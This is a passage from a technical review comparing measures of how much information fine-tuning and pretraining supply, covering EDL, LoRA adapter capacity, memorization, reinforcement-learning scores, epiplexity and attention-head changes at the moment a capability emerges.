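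The behavioral rate is not a good measure of what a model lacks. Keeping 90% of the gain from maths training took 1.03 bits per weight on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths specialist, and 0.41 on the general Qwen2.5-7B, even though the specialist presumably had less to learn. The rate is relative to the adapter's own gain, so even a small gain has a high rate if it depends on precise weights.

### How the measures compare with EDL

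| Measure | What it counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | Bits in the training answers, minus what the final model would need for as many new answers | A fixed training procedure and the final held-out loss |
| Few-parameter training | Trained parameters | The score after full fine-tuning |
| Task complexity | Every bit of a program, including its script | A target score and a way to grade answers |
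| Behavioral rate | Bits per adapter weight that preserve 90% of the gain | A finished adapter and its held-out loss |

These differences explain why the two measures can give such different numbers. *Bits That Count* reports elicitation with a few bits, while the shortest programs for maths and translation take about 4,000. Most of those 4,000 bits are Python code, which EDL doesn't count. A program that trains on data must also contain the questions, which the receiver already has in EDL. EDL also subtracts the part of the answers that stays unpredictable. In run A, the earlier example with eight training answers, a program would have to include all 8.0 bits of the answers, while EDL is 4.8 bits.

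When few bits are involved, task complexity has an advantage over EDL because it counts choices that EDL leaves out, such as the learning rate and the prompt. The learning rate is part of the script and the prompt is part of the program, so both count toward the length. Someone who tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the best one still has to write it into the program.

Task complexity doesn't measure how hard it is to find the program. For an adapter trained on 395,000 maths problems, only the size of its weights counts. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their framework to judge how much releasing a model's parameters would help people do something dangerous. The difficulty of the search matters there too, because people without a large dataset may be unable to find even a short program. But the program only has to be found once, and one as short as an 82-byte prompt is then very easy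 to share.

A short program can also teach a model something new rather than elicit what it already knows. A prompt could supply the code name "Kestrel", the earlier example of teaching, in a few bytes. To show that a short program is eliciting a capability, one has to show that the task would need a long program without the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that this length is difficult to estimate, so in practice it is a matter of judgement. The judgement is easy for school maths, but it would be harder for a specialised laboratory procedure, where the model might lack only a single fact.

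David and colleagues compared prequential coding, the basis of EDL, with the compression of updates. They taught models 128 arbitrary associations, each with one of 16 labels. They could set the true amount of information from 4 bits to 512 (the maximum for 128 independent choices among 16) by changing the rule that generated the labels. A version of the prequential codelength ranked the conditions correctly and came within a factor of 1.1 to 3.5 of the true values. The behavioral rate had no simple relationship to the amount of information. These results favour the codelength for estimating how much a model had to learn from its data.

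Trying out prompts gives an upper bound on task complexity without any training, but the other three measures require training on the task. David and colleagues tried to predict the behavioral rate from the gradients, the changes that each training example would make to the model. Across different datasets, the prediction had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the measured rate on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. But when they fixed a formula of this kind and applied it to new sets of measurements, the correlation was close to zero for Llama-3.1-8B (−0.1) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.1), and negative for Qwen3-8B (−0.4). A simpler rule, based on how far an adapter can be scaled down before it loses its benefit, closely matched the measured rates on five other models. However, this rule requires a finished adapter, and David and colleagues formulated it after measuring those rates.

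## How much information the trained parameters can hold

Most of a language model's parameters belong to weight matrices, large grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + c × BA

Here c is a fixed scaling constant, and training changes only A and B. A has r rows and B has r columns, where r is the rank of the adapter. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. A and B together have 8,192 entries at rank 1 and 131,072 at rank 16, which is still less than 1% of the number in W.

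A low rank gives the adapter few parameters in which to store information and also restricts the changes it can make. The matrix A maps the 4,096 incoming numbers to r numbers, and B maps those to the 4,096 outputs, so the adapter's output depends on its input only through those r numbers.

### Thresholds in EDL per trainable parameter

Donoway and colleagues divide EDL by the number of trainable parameters. They report that an adapter does significantly worse than full fine-tuning once this ratio passes a threshold. They put the threshold at about 0.01 to 0.1 EDL bits per trainable parameter in elicitation and above 1 in teaching. They describe the elicitation threshold as roughly 100 times lower, although 0.1 is only ten times lower than 1. They don't say how much worse an adapter must do for the difference to count as significant.

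Take a task that adds 200,000 bits of EDL. An adapter with one million parameters would be at 0.2 bits per parameter, past the elicitation threshold and well below the teaching one. Other sizes give:

| Trainable parameters | 100,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL bits per trainable parameter | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Prediction if the task is elicitation | falls behind | falls behind | unclear | keeps up |
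| Prediction if the task is teaching | probably falls behind | keeps up | keeps up | keeps up |

Between 0.01 and 1, the rule predicts success or failure only if we already know whether the training will elicit an existing capability or teach a new one. Finding out usually requires finished runs at different dataset sizes. Inferring the answer from the adapter's own performance would be circular, and Donoway and colleagues list a low threshold among the signs of elicitation. They give no threshold for tasks that involve both elicitation and teaching.

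A developer can often avoid the problem by choosing a bigger adapter. An adapter with 50 million parameters, about rank 16 for a model with 8 billion, still takes little compute to train, and both versions of the rule predict that it will succeed in the example. The developer can also get a cautious estimate of EDL before training. If the expected loss never rises during training, the expected EDL can't exceed the number of examples times the untrained model's loss. With 10,000 answers at 20 bits each, that limit is 200,000 bits. The rule seems more useful for choosing a safe size than for predicting exactly when a small adapter will fail.

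### Memorizing random data

EDL does not measure how much the parameters can store. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures this directly by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each equally likely to be any of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because learning one sequence doesn't help to predict another, a model that can encode a training sequence in 200 bits must have stored the other 504.

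The researchers added up the memorized bits across the whole dataset and repeated the experiment with more and more sequences. For each model, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorization.

Measured capacity depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 memorized bits per parameter in a different family of transformers trained on random labels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, put the limit for factual knowledge at 2 bits per parameter. Such measurements are lower bounds, because a better training procedure might store more in the same parameters.

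In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) applied the random-token method to adapters. They attached adapters of several shapes to a frozen model with 2.2 million parameters and compared them with full fine-tuning of the same model. Some adapters changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and some changed only the MLP layers, which process each position separately.

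| Trainable weights | Number | Memorized bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The MLP adapter stored about 50% more per parameter than the attention adapter, although they were almost the same size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, with 2.27 memorized bits per parameter against 0.53 for the attention adapter. Rank-1 adapters on all layers of Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and these values were still rising when training stopped. On the small model, the measured values were 14% to 34% lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000.

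The evidence on how rank affects storage efficiency is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter increased between rank 1 and rank 16, while *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026), which used tests of knowledge instead of random tokens, found that the highest rank it tested was not the most efficient. *How LoRA Remembers?* (2026) fits a power law to the loss reduction on memorized text. Under this law, a higher rank helps and longer sequences are harder to store. In all three studies, an adapter's capacity grows with its rank.

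These are bits of memorized data, which can't be compared one for one with EDL bits because an adapter full of random sequences has an EDL of about zero or less. The measurements still give an idea of an adapter's capacity. A rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 memorized bits per parameter it could hold about 10 megabytes.

### Why the elicitation threshold is not a storage limit

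An adapter with a million parameters can store about two million memorized bits. According to the elicitation threshold, it starts to fall behind at 10,000 to 100,000 bits of EDL, enough generalizable information to fill 0.5% to 5% of that capacity. In teaching, the same adapter can absorb about a million bits of EDL before it falls behind. A plain storage limit would depend on how many bits the adapter has to hold, not on whether the original model already had the skill.

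EDL per parameter can exceed the number of bits a parameter can hold, so it doesn't measure how much each parameter stores. For example, an adapter with one trainable 16-bit number can hold only 16 bits. If its learning rate is far too low, and its loss stays near 2 bits per example throughout the first pass over 10,000 examples and falls to zero only in later passes, its EDL is almost 20,000 bits. The teaching threshold may therefore reflect how fast adapters learn as well as how much they can store.

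Donoway and colleagues say that the theoretical basis for both thresholds is an open question. One possible explanation is that adapters below a certain size do worse on every task, whether the model has to learn the skill or already has it in latent form. The smallest adapter that avoids this loss of performance has a size equal to EDL divided by the threshold. Suppose a task adds a million bits of EDL when the model has to learn the skill and 10,000 bits when the skill is latent. With thresholds of 1 and 0.01, the adapter needs a million parameters in both cases. A fixed minimum size would therefore produce a high threshold for teaching and a low one for elicitation. The results of pre-teaching fit this explanation if EDL and the threshold fell by about the same factor. Researchers could test it by checking whether the required adapter size grows in proportion to EDL across several elicitation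 tasks.

An adapter may need a minimum size that has little to do with the amount of information it holds, because some changes are easy to describe but need a high rank. Doubling every output of a weight matrix W takes one number to describe, but the update that does it is W itself, which usually has a far higher rank than any ordinary adapter. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that full fine-tuning makes changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA adapters, and suggested that this may explain part of the performance gap between the two methods.

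Tan and colleagues found a case in which the small size of a model's outputs, rather than the adapter's capacity, limited how much the adapter memorized. A rank-16 adapter memorized 2.80 bits per parameter on the pretrained model but only 0.71 on a model with random parameters. The random model's outputs were so small that no token could reach a probability above about 2%, whatever the adapter did. When the researchers added a single trainable number that multiplied these outputs, the adapter memorized 3.23 bits per parameter.

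Extra parameters may also make a good update easier to find, even if fewer parameters could hold it. David and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments with corrupted maths solutions. They compressed adapters of different ranks to the same final size, a single direction stored at 1 bit per weight, and those with a higher rank during training recovered more of the lost accuracy. This evidence is only suggestive, because training on corrupted solutions is unusual.

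Memorized details of the training examples, which EDL leaves out, could also fill the adapter. In elicitation the generalizable part is small, so these details could make up most of what the adapter stores. But they don't seem to fill it when the answers are short. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised its accuracy on the task from 77% to about 95%. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters but stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples. With long worked solutions and many passes through the data, memorization could take up much more of the adapter's capacity.

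### When adapters keep up with full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, studied the same question without EDL. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on datasets for instruction following and reasoning, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. They searched for the best learning rate separately in each condition. The best rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so using one rate for both would have made at least one of them look worse than it was.

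High-rank adapters learned about as well as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank adapters followed the same learning curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The report describes this as slower learning, and their loss didn't reach a fixed floor. Whether an adapter falls behind therefore depends partly on how long training lasts, which makes a sharp threshold in bits less plausible.

LoRA sometimes fell short for reasons other than capacity. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than adapters on the MLP layers with about the same number of parameters, even on small datasets. In some settings, large batches also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. A rule based on EDL per parameter would not account for either effect unless experimenters kept adapter placement and batch size fixed.

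Thinking Machines Lab estimates the capacity a dataset requires from the total loss during the first pass of training, which is the prequential codelength. This loss is usually around 1 bit per token for language data, so 20 billion tokens require about 20 billion bits. A rank-256 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 0.7 billion parameters and could hold about 1.4 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter. That is far less than the data requires, so it is unsurprising that *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which trained on about 20 billion tokens in one set of experiments, found LoRA well behind full fine-tuning.

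That paper also reports training on about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, where limited storage is a weaker explanation. If the answers averaged 300 tokens, they would contain about 30 million bits, and a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than twice that. The paper concludes that LoRA substantially underperforms full fine-tuning at the usual low ranks, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found equal performance at high ranks and compared losses instead of test scores. These differences may explain some of the disagreement.

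Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that the codelength overestimates the capacity needed for learning that generalizes, and says that how to measure the capacity actually needed is an open question. EDL is an attempt to measure it. The strongest test of the capacity limits in *Bits That Count* would be to publish predictions for new tasks and adapter sizes before training, with learning rates tuned separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning.

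### How much information reinforcement learning supplies

In the form of reinforcement learning that Thinking Machines Lab studied, each attempt at a problem, called an episode, receives a single score. The model wrote the attempt itself, so only the score adds information about what counts as a good answer. A pass-or-fail score provides at most 1 bit on average. In supervised fine-tuning, a 1,000-token solution can provide 1,000 bits if each token provides 1 bit.

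The average information per score is much lower when success is rare. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts gets about 0.01 bits per score, and one that never succeeds learns nothing from its scores. The limit of 1 bit may not apply to other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that train a model to predict the results of its actions.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, so the scores supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, and it matched full fine-tuning with at most about 0.1 bits from the scores per trainable parameter. In elicitation, 0.1 EDL bits per parameter would be at the upper end of the range where adapters start to fall behind. The bits supplied by the scores are not EDL, so the two results don't contradict each other.

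Much smaller updates can work too. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the school maths problems of GSM8K and compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning:

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

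Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The scores from three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, could have supplied up to 90,000 bits, so the update could have kept only a tiny fraction of that maximum. An upper limit on the information supplied is therefore not evidence of how much the model needed.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Elsewhere, the same paper reports GSM8K scores of 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure taken from another study, and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Much of the rise from 76% may therefore reflect the prompt or the answer format. Averaged over GSM8K and five other maths tests, training 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from full training, which is harder to attribute to GSM8K alone.

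*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* hypothesizes that supervised fine-tuning did worse because a model that imitates a written solution has to learn its wording and style along with the method. Nothing in the solution marks which parts matter. Scores provide that information, because over many attempts only the features that affect success correlate with higher scores. However, the written solutions also differed from what the model would have written itself, and the paper acknowledges that training on the model's own solutions might give different results.

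Tan and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to each question against one another. At equal accuracy on three-digit addition, GRPO stored about 57 bits specific to the training examples, compared with 193 for supervised fine-tuning.

A second dataset contained secret codes, such as a random two-digit number that the model could only know from training. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in GRPO training, the model guessed it correctly in at most ten of 1,536 attempts. It never guessed any of the eight-digit codes. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a whole answer that the model already produces often, as in addition, but there is very little to reinforce when the model almost never produces the right answer.

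Donoway and colleagues have defined EDL only for supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet show whether reinforcement learning only elicits existing capabilities, as these results might suggest. EDL adds up the losses on correct answers that come with the data, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers itself. Most of the bits needed to encode those answers would describe random choices of wording. Encoding the scores instead would measure how well the model predicts its own success, which is a different ability from solving the problems.

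A long training run can teach a model something even when each episode supplies little information. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that training the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 5.3 million episodes. At one bit per episode, the scores could have supplied about 660 kilobytes, enough to specify a good deal that the model didn't know before.

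## Structural information in pretraining data

Some systems generate all of their own training data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can run the training, but the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. It isn't obvious where the information in those parameters came from.

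According to classical information theory, training AlphaZero created hardly any information. Applying a deterministic function f to data X can't increase its entropy, so H(f(X)) ≤ H(X). It can increase Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, by at most the length of the program for f plus a constant. These limits apply to AlphaZero because its training is a deterministic computation once someone has chosen the random seed. By the same reasoning, synthetic text contains no information beyond what was in the model and prompts that produced it, but training on such text improves models.

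*From Entropy to Epiplexity* traces the conflict to the assumption of unlimited computing power. With enough computation, one could derive perfect chess play from the rules, so recorded games would contain nothing new. A real system can't do this, so it has to learn from the games. The paper defines epiplexity as the structural information that an observer with limited computation can extract from data.

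### Separating structure from randomness

The definition applies the minimum description length principle under a time limit T. It considers every program P that can assign a probability to any possible dataset within that time. The cost of a program is its own length |P| plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the dataset X with its probabilities. P* is the cheapest program:

P* minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

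Its two costs define two quantities:

- Epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- Time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Suppose each bit in a million-bit file repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9. If the shortest program that expresses this rule is 1,000 bits long, it can encode the file in about another 469,000 bits. The file's epiplexity is then 1,000 bits, and the remaining 469,000 bits are unpredictable.

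The time limit matters most for pseudorandom strings. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. If it turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits. But an observer who can't try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds can do no better than treat every million-bit string as equally likely. A program that assigns equal probability to every string is very short, so epiplexity is close to zero and time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits.

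*From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that a generator's n-bit output has time-bounded entropy of at least n − 2 − nε and epiplexity of at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is the generator's tiny margin of imperfection. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which is a standard but unproven assumption. A deterministic computation has thus created almost a million bits of information for this observer, almost none of it structural.

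Proving that data can contain a lot of structure is harder. The paper proves only that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, and the base-2 logarithm of a trillion is about 40. The evidence for larger amounts of structure comes from trained networks.

In one experiment, the researchers used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Transformers saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Three rules of equal length gave very different results:

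| Rule | Behaviour | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Quickly reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Moving patterns that collide | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers use neural networks instead. They measure |P| by the number of bits needed to encode the training process, because counting the bits needed to store every weight would greatly overstate the information in a large model trained on little data.

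The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, so it is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long stretch of training. This estimate is crude because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference isn't necessarily an upper or lower bound. A program of the estimated length also might not run within the time limit.

The more rigorous estimate uses a method that *Requential Coding* (2026) describes in full. In prequential coding, Alice sends Bob the actual training data. Here she only needs Bob to end up with a good model, so any data of the right kind will do. Alice has a teacher model trained on the real data, and both of them have an identical student model. At each step:

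1. Alice and Bob use shared random numbers to generate the same list of candidate texts from the student.
2. Alice picks a candidate by a rule that makes her choices follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends Bob its position in the list.
3. Both train their student on that text.

Sending the position takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher to the student. This is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's texts with the student's probabilities. It is zero when the two models agree. The estimate of epiplexity is the sum over all steps:

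S ≈ KL(teacher₁ ‖ student₁) + KL(teacher₂ ‖ student₂) + …

The teacher can improve along with the student, which keeps the messages short. Suppose the student's loss is 2.0 bits at some step, the teacher's is 1.9, and the final loss is 0.4. The area method adds 1.6 bits for that step, while the teacher–student method adds roughly 0.1. If the teacher were instead fixed as the finished model, the two methods would give nearly the same result.

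In the experiments, the area estimate was typically several times larger than the estimate from training with a teacher, but the two methods ranked similar datasets in much the same order. Training with a teacher is 2 to 10 times slower, so *From Entropy to Epiplexity* recommends the area estimate for rough comparisons, especially when someone already has the loss curve of an expensive run.

### How epiplexity differs from EDL

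For a single pass over randomly ordered data, the researchers use the loss on held-out data as the final loss. The area is then the total first-pass loss minus n times the held-out loss, which is also the formula for EDL.

EDL usually describes a pretrained model learning one task, whereas epiplexity describes a randomly initialized model learning a whole corpus. A high epiplexity therefore suggests that a model trained from scratch can learn a lot from the corpus.

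Epiplexity also partly solves the learning rate problem. Its definition uses the program with the shortest total description length, so the researchers train models of many sizes for different lengths of time, tune the learning rate, and keep the run with the shortest total description length for each compute budget. A run with a learning rate that is far too low would have a large area but would rarely be kept. Poor settings can still distort the result if the researchers never tried better ones.

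*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also defines epiplexity relative to something the observer already has, such as a pretrained model. This version would be much closer to EDL, but the paper leaves it for future work.

### Learning skills that the data source never used

A model trained to predict data may need abilities that the process that produced the data didn't need. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. A model that can predict the culprit's name must have worked it out from the clues, but the writer may have chosen the culprit before adding the clues.

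The researchers built a simple version of this. A program generated sequences of 512 symbols, drawn from a set of eight, in which the probability of each symbol depended only on the one before it. The model was given the next-symbol probabilities for some of the eight symbols and had to estimate the rest from the sequence so far, a step the generating program never performed.

The model learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate them later, and its final loss matched the theoretical minimum for a model that does both. Epiplexity was higher when some of the probabilities were hidden than when all or none were, because only the mixed case requires both skills. The researchers could not tell from the value of epiplexity what the second skill was. They could identify it because they had designed the task and could calculate the loss each strategy would reach.

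### What the paper means by emergence

In this work, emergence is a property of a system and its observers, not a sudden rise in a model's test score. The standard example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells with very simple rules. An observer with plenty of computation can predict a distant future state with a short program that applies the rules repeatedly. An observer with less computation has to learn shortcuts, such as which shapes move, how fast, and what happens when they collide, and needs a longer program to describe them.

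The formal definition compares two observers with different amounts of computation as the system grows. The gap between their epiplexities stays bounded for a single step, but for many steps the additional structure that the observer with less computation needs grows without limit. The paper does not prove that the Game of Life meets this definition.

The paper instead describes an experiment with rule 54. Some models predicted the state 64 steps ahead directly, while others first wrote out intermediate states, up to one for every four steps. At low compute, the direct models had the shorter total description length, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain compute budget, the models that wrote out a state every four steps had the shorter total description length, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these models had learned to apply the rule itself. Writing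 out fewer states gave no advantage.

This result is a poor guide to forecasting an emergent capability. The researchers supplied the intermediate states during training, so the drop in epiplexity marks the point where one kind of model overtakes another, not a change within a single run. The result also shows that a better predictor can contain less structural information. The rise in epiplexity at low compute gave no warning of the drop. The researchers consider such cases uncommon and expect epiplexity to keep rising with compute on natural data.

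### The same chess games in two orders

In classical information theory, the order of the data doesn't matter, since learning X and then Y gives the same total information as learning Y and then X. But order can matter a great deal when the learner has limited computation. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, so a sequence containing the primes and their product is much easier to predict if the primes come first.

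The researchers tested this on games from Lichess, a chess website. One version of the dataset listed the moves of each game and then the final position, so the model could work out the position by following the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer which moves could have led to it.

The models had 1 million to 160 million parameters and were trained on about 5 billion tokens. When the position came first, the loss was worse but epiplexity was higher. The difference disappeared at small compute budgets, where the models probably learned only surface patterns common to both versions.

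They then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples from two new tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the two models were about equally accurate. The other task was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much. The model trained with the position first did significantly better on this task, even though its pretraining loss was worse.

The advantage may come from the task's format rather than the amount of structure. In the second task, the model is given a position and has to predict something about it, which resembles pretraining with the position first. The other model had only seen a position after all the moves that led to it. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, where the input was a sequence of moves. A fairer test would compare several orders of the same games on tasks whose format doesn't favour any of them.

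### Text, chess and images

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also compares different kinds of data, using 5 billion tokens of each and the same compute budget. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small greyscale images. More than 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable, mostly the exact brightness of each pixel. The paper suggests that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why pretraining on it transfers so widely.

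For larger datasets, the researchers use published scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. If the reducible part of the loss falls in proportion to (D₀/D)^β as the number of training tokens D grows, the area estimate for a dataset of N tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × N^(1−β)

when compute is unlimited. With the paper's constants, a trillion tokens of text contain about 90 billion bits of structure (11 gigabytes), or roughly 3% of the total information. The same number of tokens from 32-by-32-pixel images contains about 5 billion bits.

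The formula gives a higher epiplexity when loss falls more slowly, so slow, sustained improvement counts as a sign of structure. The result also depends on how the data are tokenized. Encoding images as larger visual units instead of single pixels raised their epiplexity considerably, so a comparison of text with images is partly a comparison of two encodings.

### Does more structure lead to better transfer?

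The original paper's main evidence on language models comes from Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method that draws more training data from sources on which the loss is falling fastest. The experiment used models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed text collection. The data ADO selected had higher epiplexity than data from ordinary sampling, and models trained on it did better on seven tests and at predicting two other text collections.

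*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shares two authors with the original paper, casts doubt on what this comparison shows. It describes the link between epiplexity and transfer as "largely untested". Web pages make up 41% of the study's version of the Pile, and a model trained only on those pages outperformed one trained with ADO. The share of web pages in each method's selection predicted how well its model did. ADO's earlier advantage could therefore have come from the type of text it selected.

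Su and colleagues also trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the five largest sources in the Pile. Across the five models, epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tests, but with so few sources, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.99. The sources also differ in how closely they resemble the tests, which are mostly in everyday English rather than computer code or the language of physics papers.

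Next, they used epiplexity to choose data during training. Their method, EpiSelect, fits a curve to the loss on each source, predicts how much epiplexity more data from that source would add, and favours the sources with the largest predicted gain. They tested it on a more balanced collection, with three runs per condition:

| Model parameters | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
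| 124 million | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

EpiSelect clearly beat ordinary sampling, but its advantage over ADO was negligible on the small model and half a point on the larger one. Its gains over ordinary sampling also varied by test. The larger model improved by 2.5 points on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, but only 0.3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. EpiSelect adds up predicted gains across all sources, and that total doesn't show which test will benefit.

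In another experiment, they rewarded a model for generating text that increased a second model's epiplexity. Training on this text led to higher average scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than training on text the same generator produced before it was rewarded. This supports the idea that computation alone can produce useful training data.

In *PRECOCIAL*, Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026) instead chose synthetic data by its measured effect on a task. They pretrained very small transformers, with 0.69 million parameters, on strings of abstract symbols and then fine-tuned them on real text or code. A language model repeatedly revised the program that generated the symbols, and the researchers kept a revision only if perplexity (a measure of prediction error) after fine-tuning was no higher than the lowest so far. On Wikipedia text, the search lowered perplexity from 5.46 for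 the first program to 5.28. This search needs a target task and a training run for every candidate program, whereas epiplexity can be estimated without choosing a task.

No single number for a dataset can predict every kind of transfer, as another result from Gu and colleagues shows. They also pretrained on data from a published set of generators. This improved perplexity on CodeSearchNet, a collection of Python functions, from 5.51 without pretraining to 4.77, but worsened it on CodeParrot, which is also Python code, from 3.20 to 3.39. The synthetic data, and therefore its epiplexity, was the same in both cases.

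### Which capability will appear?

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* states that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, whether or not it is relevant to a particular task. A corpus of chess games and a corpus of chemistry papers could have the same epiplexity and produce models with very different abilities. A rare skill would also add little to the total, because it has little effect on average loss. At best, a high value may predict that a model will transfer well to many tasks, but not that it will acquire a specific capability.

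Predicting a specific capability requires knowing how much of the structure in the corpus is useful for the task. The paper cites theoretical work by Achille and Soatto (2025), who show that the information shared between past data and future tasks determines how much faster a model can solve those tasks. Epiplexity doesn't separate this shared information from the rest of the structure in the corpus.

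The exact area under a loss curve is also unknown until training ends, so a forecast has to extrapolate it from a scaling law or a partial run, which works only if the loss keeps falling smoothly. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges that its general assumptions about training may fail when performance improves suddenly above some level of compute, or when a model begins to generalize long after memorizing its training data.

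## What changes inside a pretraining run when a capability appears

A quantity is an early sign of a capability only if it changes while the model still fails the task. A quantity that changes as the capability appears may help explain it, and one that changes later may be a consequence of it, but neither can be used to predict it. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring both the quantity and the model's performance at a series of checkpoints.

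The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precise such a comparison can be. For most of a Pythia run, the model trains on about 2 billion tokens between checkpoints. If two things change within the same interval, the checkpoints can't show which changed first.

### Attention patterns behind sudden capabilities

Each attention layer in a model contains several heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information it takes from that token. For the repetition task, in which the model must continue "1 … 9 1 … 8" with 9, Baherwani and colleagues found two heads with easily understood roles. One learned to attend to the previous token and the other to the token that the model should copy. Before the model could do the task, both heads spread their attention almost evenly.

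To test whether such patterns cause the improvement, the researchers compared the last checkpoint that failed with the first one that succeeded. They ran the later model on the prompt, recorded its attention weights, and inserted them into the earlier model one head at a time. Then they inserted the weights of the 16 heads with the largest effects together. This recovered most of the difference in the probability of the correct token. It also worked on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people was given an object.

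The earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what the capability required, and better attention weights were enough to produce it. But nobody could have made this change in advance, because the weights came from the later checkpoint. The experiment identifies a cause of the jump but not an early sign of it, because the attention patterns and the capability appeared in the same interval between checkpoints in all four tasks.

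The timing varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting parameters. Larger models learned the repetition task earlier on average, and all ten runs learned it at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The indirect-object task was harder, and most runs at about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) never learned it.

Even within one task, a model may learn to solve different examples at different times. The average score over many examples can therefore rise more gradually than the probability of the right answer on any one of them. Baherwani and colleagues compared several copying examples in the 410-million-parameter models and found that two examples shared, on average, about 6 of their 16 most important attention heads. By chance, they would share 1 or 2.

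### Short to describe but hard to find

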